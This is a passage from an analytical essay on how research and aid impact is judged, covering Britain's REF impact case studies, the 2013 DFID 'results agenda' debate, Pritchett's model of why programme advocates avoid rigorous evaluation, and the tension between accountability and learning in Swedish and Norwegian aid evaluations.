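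Both studies also began with technologies that worked, so neither could show how often research leads nowhere. Even the 0.3% is hard to interpret without knowing what undirected science cost. If undirected science had received 0.3% of the money, it would have been about as productive per dollar as everything else, by this way of counting.

Isenson considered studying failures but decided that they were too hard to define. His example was the Navaho missile, which never entered service but produced technology that engineers later used in many other weapons. This is a good reason not to treat a cancelled missile as failed research, but an investigator could still study failure by starting from a list of old research projects, rather than a list of weapons, and asking what became of each. Later investigators continued to start from weapons. Between 2004 and 2006, Chait, Lyons and colleagues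 examined the critical technologies in four more American weapons, including the Abrams tank and the Apache helicopter, all of which had reached full production.

### Britain pays for success stories

In Britain, tracing successes back to research affects how much money universities get. Public funding bodies share out research money using the results of the Research Excellence Framework (REF), a periodic assessment of research at British universities. The 2014 REF was the first to include impact, which counted for 20% of the overall result.

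Universities had to submit four-page case studies of how some research had changed something outside academia. These described changes that had already happened, unlike the forecasts that Chubb and Watermeyer's interviewees called made up. Expert panels scored them on a four-point scale for reach (how widely the effect had spread) and significance (how strong it was). King's College London and Digital Science's *The nature, scale and beneficiaries of research impact* (2015), an analysis paid for by the funding bodies and the Wellcome Trust, estimated that the case studies would determine about £1.6 billion of funding over five years. Universities submitted 6,975, so each was worth about £230,000 on average.

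The analysts left out 296 confidential cases and used software to sort the remaining 6,679. They counted 3,709 "unique pathways to impact", which looks like strong evidence for complexity. If research leads to impact by thousands of routes, a funder would be foolish to represent the process as a single sequence of steps.

The figure is less informative than it seems, because each pathway is just a combination of three labels: one of 149 fields of research, one of the 36 subject areas universities submitted to, and one of 60 topics that the software identified from words that often occur together. These labels don't describe how the research led to the impact. Two drugs that reached patients by the same steps could count as different pathways because their inventors worked in different fields.

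There are also 149 × 36 × 60 = 321,840 possible combinations. Giving each case one label of each kind at random would have produced about 6,610 different combinations, nearly one per case. So a large number of pathways isn't in itself evidence of complexity, since random labels would have produced even more. The real total is lower, probably because fields and topics tend to go together. As one would expect, many of the cases in clinical medicine (about 41%) concerned clinical guidance, and most of those in education (69%) concerned schools.

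The case studies support a more modest version of the complexity view. Research that informed government policy came from all four broad subject groups, including the arts and humanities, and most cases drew on more than one field. No single measure would suit both a cancer drug and a museum exhibition. The analysts had hoped to calculate a return on investment, but they could not combine the roughly 70,000 numbers they found in the descriptions of impact. Some of these numbers referred to benefits that had not happened yet, such as how many people might one day use a new drug.

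Even the health cases were difficult to add up. Health economists often measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, each equivalent to a year of perfect health. Only 25 cases mentioned the term, and 11 of those used it to show the gains from the research. The analysts put the total at around £2 billion but called the estimate very crude. One difficulty was that some universities valued a QALY at £25,000 and others at up to £40,000, so the same gain could be worth 60% more in one case study than in another.

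The time window limited the evidence here too. The rules generally admitted only research published since 1993 and impact between 2008 and mid-2013, so a discovery from 1980 could not appear however important it had become. King's College London and Digital Science estimated that research takes three to nine years to have an impact, depending on the subject, whereas earlier studies of medical research had found lags of 15 to 20 years. The analysts warned readers to treat their figures with considerable caution because the structure of the assessment had produced them.

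### The research nobody wrote up

Universities decide which cases to submit, and with £230,000 at stake they naturally choose good ones. The analysts found the language of the case studies "universally positive", and the panels gave 84% of them one of the top two grades. We can't tell from the scores alone whether British research is extremely useful, universities are good at picking strong cases, or the panels were generous.

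Suppose two universities have each finished 500 research projects, and each has to submit 28 case studies, the median number in 2014. At the first university, 30 projects (6%) had a real impact, and at the second, 300 (60%) did. Both have enough successes to fill their quota with true stories. A funder who reads all 56 case studies may learn a great deal about those projects but almost nothing about which university's research is more often useful, so the likelihood ratio described in the previous section is close to 1.

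The REF therefore judges universities on their best work rather than their typical work. That may be a sensible policy. If a few large successes justify the cost of everything else, most of the value is in the best cases, and a university that can't find 28 of them probably has a problem. But the collection can't show that British research usually benefits society, or that the unsuccessful projects were worth their cost.

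To estimate the success rate, a funding body could draw 100 finished projects at random and find out what happened to each. If five turned out to have had an impact, the true rate would probably lie between about 2% and 11%. That range is wide, but no number of volunteered success stories could provide even that estimate. People may prefer to start with the successes because this work would be dull and some of the answers embarrassing.

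### Checking one case study

Individual case studies can still be falsified. In one of the 2014 cases, the university claimed that its research on same-day diagnostic tests for tuberculosis had improved access to care and reduced patients' costs in Malawi, Nigeria, Nepal and several other countries. Each part of that claim could have turned out to be false.

| Part of the claim | What would count against it |
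|---|---|
| The university did the research | None of its staff worked on the studies |
| The research came before the change | Clinics already offered same-day tests when the studies appeared |
| Health officials used it | The officials responsible relied on other evidence |
| Patients benefited | Patients made as many trips, and paid as much, as before |
| The research made the difference | Countries whose officials had never seen it changed just as quickly |

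The first two parts are hoop tests that anyone with the publication dates could check in an afternoon, much as evaluators did with the toolkit that was supposed to have influenced Amman. The third part requires interviews or documents. The REF's template helps with this because every case study must end with a list of sources that could corroborate it.

In the fourth part, a case study can treat evidence for one claim as evidence for another. Clinics may not use a test that officials have put into their guidelines. King's College London and Digital Science similarly note that citations in British clinical guidelines show that research has reached a formal recommendation, but not that doctors have taken it up. Commercial claims vary in the same way. Of the 200 technology cases the analysts read that mentioned patents, licences or new companies, 64 had universities reporting revenue from sales.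 In another 38, the university reported an industrial partner but gave no financial information, and a partnership can end without any sales.

The last part is the hardest to check, and the REF asks for less. When several universities had worked on the same advance, each could submit it, provided that its own research had made a "distinct and material contribution". This is fair to the universities, since a discovery may well have needed all of them. But the REF rewards contribution without settling how much of the benefit was due to each university's research, so two universities can both describe the whole benefit without either saying anything false. The analysts found around 100 pairs of case studies with very similar text, some of them from different universities. Adding up the benefits in the whole collection would therefore count some of them twice.

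## The dispute over measuring results in British aid

While British universities were preparing their case studies for the 2014 REF, people who worked on foreign aid were also arguing about evidence. The Department for International Development (DFID), the ministry then in charge of most British aid, wanted proof that its money achieved something. Critics said that this kind of proof suited vaccines and bridges but not social change. In January 2013, two of these critics argued with two senior DFID advisers on a blog run by Duncan Green of the charity Oxfam.

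### What DFID asked for

People in the aid business called DFID's demands the "results agenda". Before starting a programme, staff had to write a business case that set out the evidence for it and compared it with alternatives, including doing nothing. They also had to show that programmes delivered results and were good value for money. Ministers had protected the aid budget while cutting others, so they needed to justify it to taxpayers. Justine Greening, the minister in charge, told her party's conference in October 2012 that she wanted to invest in what works and to find out what works where nobody knew.

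DFID had trouble meeting this standard. In 2012 its quality assurance unit examined 29 business cases and found the evidence in 17 weak enough to need revision. DFID (2013) acknowledged this when it published a survey of its staff.

Opponents of the agenda had first met in September 2010 as "the Big Pushback", later renamed the Big Push Forward. According to the Institute of Development Studies' *The Big Push Forward*, they thought funders took too narrow a view of what has value and how to measure it. According to the report of their April 2013 conference, *The politics of evidence* (2020), participants distinguished evidence of what works from evidence about performance. A trial that compares villages with and without a new kind of school can show whether such schools work, while a quarterly count of trained teachers shows only whether a charity is keeping its promises. DFID's advisers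 mostly defended trials and other research, while many aid workers were complaining about the counts.

### Three posts in three days

Rosalind Eyben and Chris Roche, two of the organisers of that conference, wrote first. In *The political implications of evidence-based approaches* (2013), they argued that "evidence" had come to mean proof from rigorous trials. The idea came from medicine, and the government elected in 1997 spread it to other fields because it wanted to show that it based its decisions on facts rather than ideology. Eyben and Roche thought the idea worked badly where people disagree about what the problem is, as they usually do in aid programmes.

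Eyben and Roche's main charge was that the approach builds an "anti-politics firewall". A donor that treats poverty as a technical problem doesn't have to discuss who holds power and who benefits from the way things are. It starts to see poor people as patients rather than as citizens with a say, and it may serve powerful local interests without noticing. Eyben and Roche wanted aid agencies to examine their own power, support local people in solving problems, and run fewer projects that "demand omniscience before they have even begun".

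Chris Whitty, DFID's chief scientific adviser, and Stefan Dercon, its chief economist, replied the next day in *The evidence debate continues* (2013), accusing the critics of attacking straw men. They argued that nobody thought aid was purely technical, and that randomised trials were only one method among many. They added that trials were not limited to individuals, since researchers had spent thirty years developing ways to test policies on whole communities.

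Whitty trained as a doctor when the last senior opponents of evidence-based medicine were about to retire. They told him that every patient is different, and that nobody can generalise from a mass of data to the complexity of a human situation. They lost the argument, and over ten years the chance of dying from a heart attack fell by 40%. Whitty and Dercon put special weight on treatments that experts had agreed should work, but that doctors gave up after they failed in tests. They thought aid agencies had tested so little of their own work that "we don't know what is pointless".

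The old doctors were appealing to complexity, and Whitty and Dercon had a good answer. Patients do differ, but random assignment spreads the differences across both groups, so a trial can show whether a treatment helps on average. The 40% fall in deaths is weaker evidence than it looks, because it compares deaths before and after a change in medical practice without estimating what would have happened otherwise. DFID's own reviewers might have sent back a business case that relied on it. The trials of particular heart treatments are much better evidence.

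Whitty and Dercon also argued that researchers could both study power and test what works. Researchers had tested quotas for female leaders in rural India, a highly political policy, and found good effects. Others had struggled to find consistent benefits from programmes that let communities direct their own development. Whitty and Dercon accepted that people know far more about building bridges over the Zambezi, or ridding cattle of the disease rinderpest, than about reducing police corruption or violence against women. They thought this was because people had spent decades systematically testing solutions for bridges and rinderpest. They called it a "feeble assertion" to excuse the gaps elsewhere by saying that development is too difficult or complicated.

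A day later, Eyben and Roche replied in *Evidence and results wonkwar final salvo (for now)* (2013) that bridges and rinderpest are complicated problems, whereas police corruption is complex, because many people are involved and they don't agree. (Mowles, as described earlier, rejects this way of dividing up problems.) They wrote that social change is "emergent and messy" and that nobody can ever understand all the relationships that produce it. They compared good aid workers to surfers who look for waves already going in the direction their agency wants. They denied having said that rigorous evidence wasn't worth the trouble. Sociologists and anthropologists had already collected a good deal of it on quotas and community projects, and Eyben and Roche wondered whether economists had to discover something before it counted.

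The comparison with surfing raises a problem they didn't discuss. An agency that backs movements already likely to win will see many of them win, whether or not its support makes any difference. If such movements succeed 70% of the time when the support matters and 65% of the time when it doesn't, a success has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.08. The agency could collect success stories for years and learn almost nothing about whether its support helps.

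Eyben and Roche also asked DFID whether it had studied how its rules on results and value for money changed the way its own staff behaved, which was a fair question. They found it odd that people who wanted more evidence seemed reluctant to collect it on this subject. Whitty and Dercon chose not to write a second post.

By then the two sides agreed on quite a lot. Both thought that context and politics matter, that political institutions are often biased against the poor, and that research needs a mix of methods. Both admitted that nobody knows much about whether aid agencies can bring about large social changes, and that everyone, including experts, is often wrong. They still disagreed about how far a finding from one place can guide decisions in another, and about whether DFID was ignoring evidence it already had.

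Summing up the debate in *So What do I take Away from The Great Evidence Debate*, Green (2013) thought the two sides had largely talked past each other. He quoted a reader, Marcus Jenal, who said that everyone wanted to know whether aid worked, and that the complaint was about the partly absurd effects of DFID's way of finding out. Green was most impressed by Whitty and Dercon on failure, and called the idea that the job of evidence is to show that things don't work a "Popperian twist". But he doubted that this was politically possible, because organisations often hide failures to protect their funding. In a poll of about 500 readers, Whitty and Dercon beat Eyben and Roche by 34% to 31%, or about 15 votes.

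### Why an advocate may prefer not to know

The economist Lant Pritchett had already given a reason for Green's doubt. Pritchett (2002) argued in *It pays to be ignorant* that so few public programmes are rigorously evaluated because their promoters can lose political support, and so money, if they obtain a credible estimate of what the programmes do.

The advocate in his model wants as much funding as possible for a programme and must win over three groups. A blog summary, *This is the fourth summary and commentary on the essays in Reinventing* (2009), describes them as core supporters, the general public, and hard-headed economists. Core supporters are easy to persuade because they are very altruistic or have a stake in the programme, such as a contract to deliver it. The public wants more in return for its money. The economists believe only rigorous trials. The advocate must decide whether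 to pay for a trial or run a pilot and advertise it.

The amounts below are invented.

| Group | Benefit they require per pound spent | Evidence they accept | What they would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core supporters | 50p | The advocate's word | £10 million |
| General public | £2 | The advocate's word, unless there is a trial | £80 million |
| Economists | £3 | A rigorous trial | £10 million |

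If the advocate advertises a benefit of £4 per pound, core supporters and the public believe it and give £90 million. If she pays for a trial, everyone will learn the true figure. Suppose it is either £4, in which case all three groups give and she raises £100 million, or £1, in which case only the core supporters give and she raises £10 million. If she thinks the probability of £4 is p, she can expect to raise £(10 + 90p) million after a trial. That is more than £90 million only if p is above 8/9, or about 89%.

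An advocate who is 80% sure that her programme works would expect £82 million after a trial, so she would advertise instead. She needn't be dishonest, and she is probably right about the programme. More generally, if the public would give M and the economists E, she does better without a trial whenever p, her probability that the programme works, is below M / (M + E). The cost of the trial makes it even less attractive. But some programmes are so effective that advocates do well to evaluate them. The summary's examples are vaccination and PROGRESA, a Mexican programme.

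Her decision depends heavily on how easily advertisements persuade the public. If they work only half the time, she can expect £50 million from advertising, and a trial becomes worthwhile once she is 44% sure of the programme. If the public gives nothing without a trial, she has strong reason to run one as long as it is cheap. DFID's demand for evidence in each business case can be seen as an attempt to make the middle group harder to satisfy.

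A careful public could also treat the lack of a trial as a bad sign, but this works only if other advocates run trials. When nobody does, the public can't tell good programmes from bad ones. The summary describes how advocates can end up tacitly agreeing not to run them. The promoter of a more effective programme might gain by leaking a rival's bad results, but the leak tends to hurt the leaker later. Calling effects too complex to measure could help such an agreement last, since it is more respectable than admitting that measuring them might lose the advocates funding.

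The scarcity of evaluations has more mundane possible explanations than Pritchett's, so it doesn't prove him right. According to an article in Boston Review, an agency pays for an evaluation while much of the benefit goes to others who learn from it, and aid officials are rewarded for getting programmes running rather than for building evidence. These explanations predict too few evaluations of good programmes as well as bad ones. Pritchett's model predicts that advocates will evaluate the programmes they are surest of, so looking at which programmes get evaluated could distinguish the explanations.

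Advocates may also have less to fear from evaluation than the model assumes, because results may seldom affect budgets. Michelle Rao compared 128 evaluations with what governments later spent on the same programmes. VoxDev reports that she found no relationship between the findings and later budgets, even though governments had collaborated on more than half of the evaluations and their officials could hardly have missed the results. Arcand (2013) models how this can happen even when the person in charge is rational. If an official is 90% sure that a programme is good, and then sees a disappointing result that is three times as likely from a useless programme as from a good one, the official should still be 75% sure. But if results seldom affect budgets, evaluation also does less to prevent the failures that worried Whitty and Dercon.

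### Pritchett against the counters

Pritchett agreed with DFID on one point. In an interview on Oxfam's blog, he told Green that the results agenda was crucial for getting organisations to care about performance instead of how much they spend. But he objected to what he called "thin" accountability, which covers only the small part of a person's work about which anyone can establish objective facts. "Thick" accountability is the full story people tell to justify what they have done to those whose respect they want, such as colleagues and friends. Thin accountability is enough to run a post office or build a road well, but Pritchett thought that almost any complex institution that performs well relies on the thick kind.

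He was also hostile to the fashion for randomised trials, which he called "a tool to cut funding, not to increase learning". A trial usually compares one or two versions of a project with no project, although a real project could take many forms and may depend on others running alongside it. He thought results from one country seldom held in another. In later slides, Pritchett (2019) added that such trials have no special influence on political decisions, and shouldn't have any.

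So the 2002 model isn't an argument for more indicators. An advocate who counts trained teachers looks accountable but still doesn't know whether the children learn anything. Thick accountability is weak in a different way, because people can usually find a flattering story to tell. It works best when the listeners know the work well enough to disbelieve them. A surgeon's colleagues often do, but a donor in London hearing about a reform coalition in another country probably doesn't.

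### Does writing it down help?

In 2018 DFID and its American counterpart, USAID, set up a programme to support adaptive management, in which staff keep changing a project in response to what they learn. In *Making adaptive rigour work*, Ramalingam, Wild and Buffardi (2019) recommended how to do it. They conceded that people in large bureaucracies can see adaptive management as an excuse for "making things up as you go along", and that adaptive projects had often kept poor records of why staff made their decisions.

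Their remedy, "adaptive rigour", is a record of what staff intended, decided and did, with the evidence and reasons. They suggest entries of the form "we observe x, which means y, so we will do z". They argue that funders should judge the organisations they pay on how well those organisations have learned and tested their approach, rather than on how closely they followed a plan.

Staff may also change what they measure. The paper's example is a health project in a country at war. The project first trains clinic staff to cope with violent incidents and measures their resilience. Later it tries to change the behaviour of the armed groups and measures the number of attacks. This is sensible, because a team that kept measuring only resilience would not learn whether its new work was reducing attacks.

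A log like this lets an auditor check that staff met when they should have, looked at evidence and gave reasons. Hernandez, Ramalingam and Wild (2019), in *Towards evidence-informed adaptive management*, want an auditable trail because decisions to adapt often "just happen" and leave no record. They would require stronger evidence for decisions that are costly or hard to reverse, and might ask outsiders to challenge a team's plans. These are good rules, but a team could follow all of them without helping anyone.

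Whether the log makes an impact claim falsifiable depends on what staff write in it before they see the results. Suppose the health team writes in January that training will halve the share of nurses who resign after an attack, from 20% to 10%, by December. If 20% still resign, the log contains evidence against the training, and that evidence stays there when the team moves on to the armed groups. If the team only writes in December that the situation has changed and it will try something else, the log records a decision but no failed prediction. Hernandez and colleagues come close to requiring the January entry, since they want teams to ask whether evidence supports or refutes their hypotheses, but they don't require teams to have made a dated prediction before changing course.

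Changing measures also makes success easier to find. For example, each measure might have a 20% chance of improving if a project is useless and a 60% chance if it works. An improvement on a single measure chosen in advance then has a likelihood ratio of 3. But if the team can keep switching until a measure improves, trying up to five, it has about a 67% chance of finding an improvement in a useless project and a 99% chance in one that works, assuming the measures are independent. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.5. Choosing the measure afterwards is one of the ways to protect a claim from refutation, but a complete log at least lets readers count the measures the team gave up.

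Ramalingam and colleagues would have the project team do the monitoring, rather than outsiders brought in to ensure independence. They hope this will make staff more willing to admit mistakes, which is plausible, but it leaves people who want the project to continue in charge of recording its results.

They also say that deciding when to stop is a judgement call, which should take account of how quickly that type of project usually works. Cash payments to poor families may bring steady gains, while a government reform may do nothing for years and then have a sudden effect. A team that expects a sudden effect, like the institute waiting for its tipping point, needs to write down how long it is prepared to wait.

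Adaptive management done properly is also expensive. According to a post from ODI, the London think tank that led the programme, many organisations have simply relabelled existing projects as adaptive. By the post's account, monitoring and evaluation normally take 5–10% of a project's budget, but one adaptive training programme spent 30% on them. Recording a dated prediction would add almost nothing to that cost.

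### What the agenda did to staff

DFID partly answered Eyben and Roche's question within six months. In July 2013 it sent a survey about evidence to 552 of its staff, and 446 (81%) replied. About 60% reported that colleagues in their area were spending more time and resources on evidence than three years before. When asked how this had affected development results, 45% thought it had a positive effect, 23% thought it had none and 26% didn't know. In focus groups, staff believed that evidence ought to help but couldn't say for sure that it did.

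Some of the effort seemed to be for show. One staff member wrote that people were more concerned to appear to use evidence well than confident in judging it. Focus group participants said that managers often cared about evidence for the business case but not for the rest of the programme, as one would expect if staff treated evidence as a requirement for getting money approved. DFID also found that people who reported larger increases in effort tended to report larger benefits, but because the same people gave both answers, enthusiasm for evidence could explain both.

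DFID's survey covered the use of evidence but not the reporting of results, which is what many aid workers resented. Eyben and Roche mentioned in their first post that the Big Push Forward was asking practitioners how they experienced the results agenda. The network's conference that April led to a book of case studies, which Eyben and Guijt's *Introduction* presents. People who bring their experiences to a network that exists to resist the agenda are likely to have complaints, and case studies can't show how common a problem is. DFID's survey reached a broad sample of staff but didn't compare similar offices with heavy and light reporting, so the effect of reporting remains uncertain.

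Later research suggests that reporting and learning became separate, a conflict that evaluators in other countries know well. Yanguas (2023), in *The Politics of "What Works"*, reviews studies of aid agencies and describes a "dual track" system, in which headquarters collects results to account for money while project staff learn separately. He concludes that agencies use evidence mainly to justify choices rather than to make them. In a survey published in 2021, most donors were satisfied with their monitoring and evaluation systems but had trouble using the results to learn or make decisions.

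Yanguas also describes a British case about research itself. In 2015 the government set up the Global Challenges Research Fund, with £1.5 billion of aid money to spend by 2021 on research that would help poorer countries. The business ministry ran it and left the organisations distributing the money to define and measure impact. In 2017 the Independent Commission for Aid Impact, a public watchdog, found that after fifteen months the fund still had no tools for measuring its results, and that the universities taking part knew little about the policymakers they were supposed to influence. By 2019 a contractor was developing a theory of change, but the commission warned that the theory had come too late to shape much of the research.

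The fund's goals were settled too late for it to be judged a failure against them, so there was no need to appeal to complexity. Yanguas suspects that influencing policy was never the main aim, and that ministers wanted to move aid money from DFID to other departments. An Australian scheme shows that a funder can do better. It spent 58 million Australian dollars on development research between 2007 and 2016, and a later study found that only 40% of its projects had a verifiable, direct claim of impact. Unlike the REF's case studies, that figure takes account of the projects without such a claim.

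In 2020 the government merged DFID into the Foreign Office. There is much less evidence on how results reporting has affected aid staff since then, and a before-and-after comparison would be hard to interpret because the merger changed so much else. In the United States, the government has dismantled USAID, and some supporters of aid now hope to regain political support with more randomised trials. Moss, in *More evidence won't save development*, thinks this is a mistake, because support in Congress turned out to be so shallow it barely existed. If he is right, the middle group in Pritchett's model can withdraw its support for reasons unrelated to whether the programmes work.

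## Learning and accountability in Swedish and Norwegian aid evaluation

Despite the dual track that Yanguas described, most aid agencies officially expect one evaluation to serve both accountability and learning. In 1991 the OECD's committee of aid donors agreed that evaluations should provide lessons for future aid and a basis for accountability, including information for the public.

Learning and accountability both require finding out what a project did, and one evaluation for both is cheaper than two. Aid also needs evaluation more than most public services do, because the people who pay for it never use it. Norwegian taxpayers don't see the clinics they fund in Mozambique, and the clinics' patients can't vote in Norway. Lindkvist and Kennedy-Chouane (2024), in *Independence*, describe this as a broken feedback loop that information about results can partly repair.

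The people who know most about what went wrong in a project often have the most to lose from a report about it. If a manager expects an evaluation to decide her next budget, she has a reason to keep quiet about a failed training course, even if colleagues in other countries are about to run the same one.

### When an employer can count only one task

Even a manager with nothing to hide may neglect learning. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, wanted to explain why employers often pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well and their workers would respond strongly to bonuses. They argued that most jobs involve several tasks that compete for a worker's time, so a bonus for a task that the employer can measure draws effort away from one that it can't.

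Suppose an aid worker has two tasks: training nurses, which her employer can count, and finding out why earlier courses failed, which it can't. Let t hours a week on either task be worth 10√t to the employer, so that each extra hour adds less than the one before. On a flat salary, she works 40 hours a week and splits them equally, as her employer asks, and her work is worth about 89. If the employer starts paying a bonus for each nurse trained, she spends all 40 hours on training, and the value of her work falls to about 63. Even if the bonus makes her work 50 hours, the value is only about 71. She would have to spend 80 hours a week on training for her work to be worth as much as it was without the bonus.

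The employer therefore does better with the flat salary, even though it can count trained nurses perfectly. This holds only if the employee is willing to investigate failures without extra pay. If she isn't, dropping the bonus may reduce training without producing any learning. The employer could also give the two tasks to different people, so that a bonus for one task can't draw time from the other.

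The reward for a successful aid project is usually the next grant, and evaluators can count the nurses it trained more easily than they can tell whether anyone understood why the last course failed.

### Twenty reports and seven officials

Reinertsen, Bjørkdahl and McNeill (2017), in *Confronting the Contradiction*, looked for a conflict between accountability and learning in forty years of Swedish and Norwegian aid. They started from the deliberately strong hypothesis that the two are incompatible. They read 20 evaluation reports closely, mostly Swedish ones on health and Norwegian ones on energy and fisheries. They also studied manuals and newsletters, and interviewed seven senior evaluation officials, five in Sweden and two in Norway. A Swedish government committee that evaluates aid supported the work.

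Most of the reports explained fairly well what had happened and who deserved praise or blame, but their recommendations often had little to do with the explanation. In 1985, evaluators of a Norwegian fisheries project on Lake Turkana described a drying lake and a good deal of corruption, but most of their recommendations concerned how the project was organised. In 2007, evaluators of Norwegian aid for electricity found that governments lacked the will to carry out their plans, but advised them to implement their existing measures against corruption. In 2001, evaluators of Swedish health aid to Vietnam worried that the country depended too much on aid, but recommended that Sweden continue its support, and the same concern and recommendation appeared in another report five years later.

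A Swedish evaluation of health aid to Angola bears most directly on the dispute about complexity. The evaluators blamed the aid's failure mainly on the civil war, and wrote that health depends on a broad range of social, economic and cultural factors. They devoted half a page of their 140-page report to whether aid could improve health at all in a country at war. If it couldn't, Sida, the Swedish aid agency, needed to know that before it funded health projects in another country at war.

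Reinertsen and colleagues trace much of this to the terms of reference, the agency's instructions to evaluators. These specified in detail how to record what had happened but left little room for context or uncertainty.

The officials interviewed thought that those who took part in an evaluation learned most from it, especially the outside consultants, who then left for other jobs. Staff at the agencies also changed posts often, sometimes before an evaluation had finished. Few people had time to read the reports, and one official complained that the ministry's "absorption capacity is zero". Learning that went beyond the project itself, which another official called "big learning", was rare.

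Timing made it harder for project staff to be candid. Evaluators often arrived just before a decision on whether to continue a project, so its staff expected an audit and became anxious. One official suggested evaluating after the decision, but another objected that the evaluation would then be less useful.

Sweden left most evaluation to staff running programmes and published 50 reports in 2015, while Norway's central unit commissioned nine large ones. Yet officials in both countries found it hard to spread lessons. In 1999 Sida, Sweden's aid agency, set up a formal system for managers to respond to evaluations, partly to promote learning. A 2006 review found that the system had contributed little, and one official thought it had reduced learning to "action points".

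Reinertsen and colleagues dropped their strong hypothesis. They concluded that learning and accountability can be compatible within a project but involve fundamental trade-offs overall, and that in practice accountability crowds out learning. They want agencies to discuss these trade-offs openly and expect less from both aid and evaluation. They also want agencies to ask, before each evaluation, whether they need a report, outside evaluators or recommendations from those evaluators. The people who will use an evaluation could write the recommendations instead and be accountable for carrying them out. Reinertsen and colleagues also call for a public debate about whether accountability deserves its current priority.

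The evidence that accountability crowded out learning is weaker than the evidence that little learning took place. Reinertsen and colleagues did not compare these evaluations with similar ones that nobody would use to judge a project. They also did not interview people whose projects had been judged, so any evidence that such people hide mistakes is second-hand. One evaluation in their sample, of support for children's rights, put learning first. Sida and its Norwegian counterpart, Norad, asked the evaluators to involve many people, including children, but mostly aid staff took part because time ran short, not because people feared being judged.

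These systems also may not have provided much accountability. Norad's evaluation department sends the ministry a list of recommended actions. The ministry has six weeks to respond and a year to report on progress, but if it does neither, the department can only make that public. The evaluator Jacques Toulemonde wrote in the European Evaluation Society's *Evaluation Connections February 2016* (2016) that most aid evaluations look designed for accountability, but that funders seldom use them to question managers about poor results. Such evaluations can make people defensive even when nobody has to answer for a failure.

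### Four positions

In a 2022 article, Reinertsen, Bjørkdahl and McNeill sorted the wider debate into four positions: that accountability and learning are complementary, that they are in tension but reconcilable, that more of one means less of the other, and that they are irreconcilable.

Caroline Heider, then head of evaluation at the World Bank, argued in the European Evaluation Society's newsletter that learning and accountability are inseparable. Planners choose their own objectives, and an agency that never checks whether it met them can't learn from its efforts. She thought a culture of blame, not accountability, stops people learning. But in the same year her department found that the Bank's self-evaluations were less useful for learning because their purpose was largely to produce ratings.

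Guijt (2010), in *Exploding the myth of incompatibility between accountability and learning*, calls the conflict between the two "nonsensical", since understanding whether something works requires both. In a passage that ConnexUs quotes, she describes how they still clash in practice when agencies praise learning but then demand proof of results against targets, which distorts the data. Her remedies include making what people learned one of the measures of success and collecting evidence in time for staff's next round of planning.

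Kogen (2018), in *What have we learned here?*, doubts that learning or accountability, as donors now use these ideas, will improve aid. She wants evaluators to develop theories of social change, for example about violence against women, and to study how projects are designed and run. Picciotto (2018), in *Accountability and learning in development evaluation*, summarises her as complaining that donors defend aid by asking whether it works, and so neglect why and how. He largely agrees but thinks evaluators could fix this by properly using the criteria they already have.

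Rosalind Eyben, who argued with DFID's advisers in 2013, had taken the most pessimistic view in 2005. When a United Nations report called for more coherent planning, she compared the recommendation to prescribing brandy for a hangover.

| Position | What it implies for a funder | Who fits it best |
|---|---|---|
| Complementary | Hold people to account, and they will learn more | Heider, Picciotto |
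| Reconcilable tension | Design evaluations so that the two stop clashing | Guijt |
| Trade-off | Choose which purpose matters more each time | Kogen, Reinertsen and colleagues |
| Irreconcilable | Change the system of targets and reporting itself | Eyben |

Picciotto had also run evaluation at the World Bank, so both people in the first row had led an office that was supposed to serve learning and accountability. Reinertsen and colleagues similarly noticed that official manuals tend to call the two purposes complementary, while independent academics are more likely to call them irreconcilable. People may believe what their jobs require, but the officials also have more experience of trying to serve both purposes.

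Defenders of complementarity can also protect it from evidence. When Reinertsen and colleagues gave officials examples of conflict between learning and accountability, they often replied that better evaluations would achieve both. Some treated poor evaluations as "not best practice" and therefore less interesting to discuss. If every failure is blamed on bad work, no failure can count against the idea. It would become testable if its defenders defined a good evaluation beforehand, then compared how often good and bad ones changed anyone's plans.

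### Lowe's alternative

In *Escaping the Trap of 'Impact' Measurement*, the management researcher Toby Lowe (2025) wants funders to stop asking organisations to demonstrate their impact. In an earlier post, he argued that such demands produce "fantasy data" instead of accountability, and that organisations should be held accountable for experimenting and learning together.

Part of the argument is about complexity. British government researchers mapped 108 factors that contribute to obesity. Lowe imagines someone running weight-loss classes within this system. One member sees a film that changes how she cooks, another gets a job with a healthy canteen, and a third loses his job and can't afford good food. Lowe concludes that no one can tell what difference the classes made.

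Lowe goes too far in rejecting randomised trials on the grounds that nobody can control causes that nobody can see. If organisers offered places in a weight-loss class by lottery, this objection would fail for the same reason as doctors' old objection to evidence-based medicine. The argument is stronger for a change that happens once, in one place, with nothing to compare it with. But it also undermines Lowe's own claim that the learning approach works, for which Lowe cites more than 80 case studies. If nobody can tell what difference a weight-loss class made, those studies can't show what difference this way of managing made either.

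Lowe's other argument, about corrupted data, doesn't depend on complexity. The psychologist Donald Campbell warned in 1979 that the more decisions depend on a number, the more people will distort it. According to Lowe, an unpublished review found that a programme at England's Big Lottery Fund had given more than £1 billion in grants over ten years and that every grant had delivered its expected outcomes, even though those years included a financial crash and deep cuts to public spending.

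Only Lowe's account of the review is public. If it is right, projects reported success whether or not they had worked, so a reported success had a likelihood ratio of about 1 and gave the fund no information. That is strong evidence against relying on grantees' own reports when their funding depends on them. It doesn't show that the projects' success was impossible to assess, since the fund could have sent somebody to visit fifty of them chosen at random.

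Lowe also cites a 2018 review of research on managing workers by targets, in which more than 80% of studies found people gaming the figures and 74% found them lying. These are percentages of studies, not of workers. The review was about unintended consequences, so it probably included many studies by researchers who were looking for them.

Lowe wants funders to ask how an organisation is experimenting with others, what it has learned and how, and what it changed as a result. When a reader asked whether funders should still evaluate progress towards a goal, Lowe replied that this information is useful for understanding the whole system but doesn't much help an organisation that wants to know how to improve. Sida and Climate KIC, a European climate organisation, have already tried something similar. They set up a fund that asked applicants what they had learned by bringing together the people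 involved in a problem. The fund gave some applicants development grants to plan experiments, then funded the experiments as research.

These questions are better than asking for a promise of impact, but Campbell's warning applies to them too. If funders give money to organisations that report learning, organisations will report it. The lottery fund could have given away another £1 billion and had every grantee report that it had learned a great deal, whether or not it was true.

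### What would show that nobody had learned

An organisation can always answer a question about what it has learned, so a funder needs to know what the answer would look like if the organisation had learned nothing.

Part of the difficulty is how learning is defined. Reinertsen and colleagues define it as actively acquiring new knowledge, so a consultant who writes a report has learned something even if nobody else reads it. Under the definition used in most earlier work on learning in organisations, something must change as a result. This stricter definition is more useful to a funder because outsiders can check for a change.

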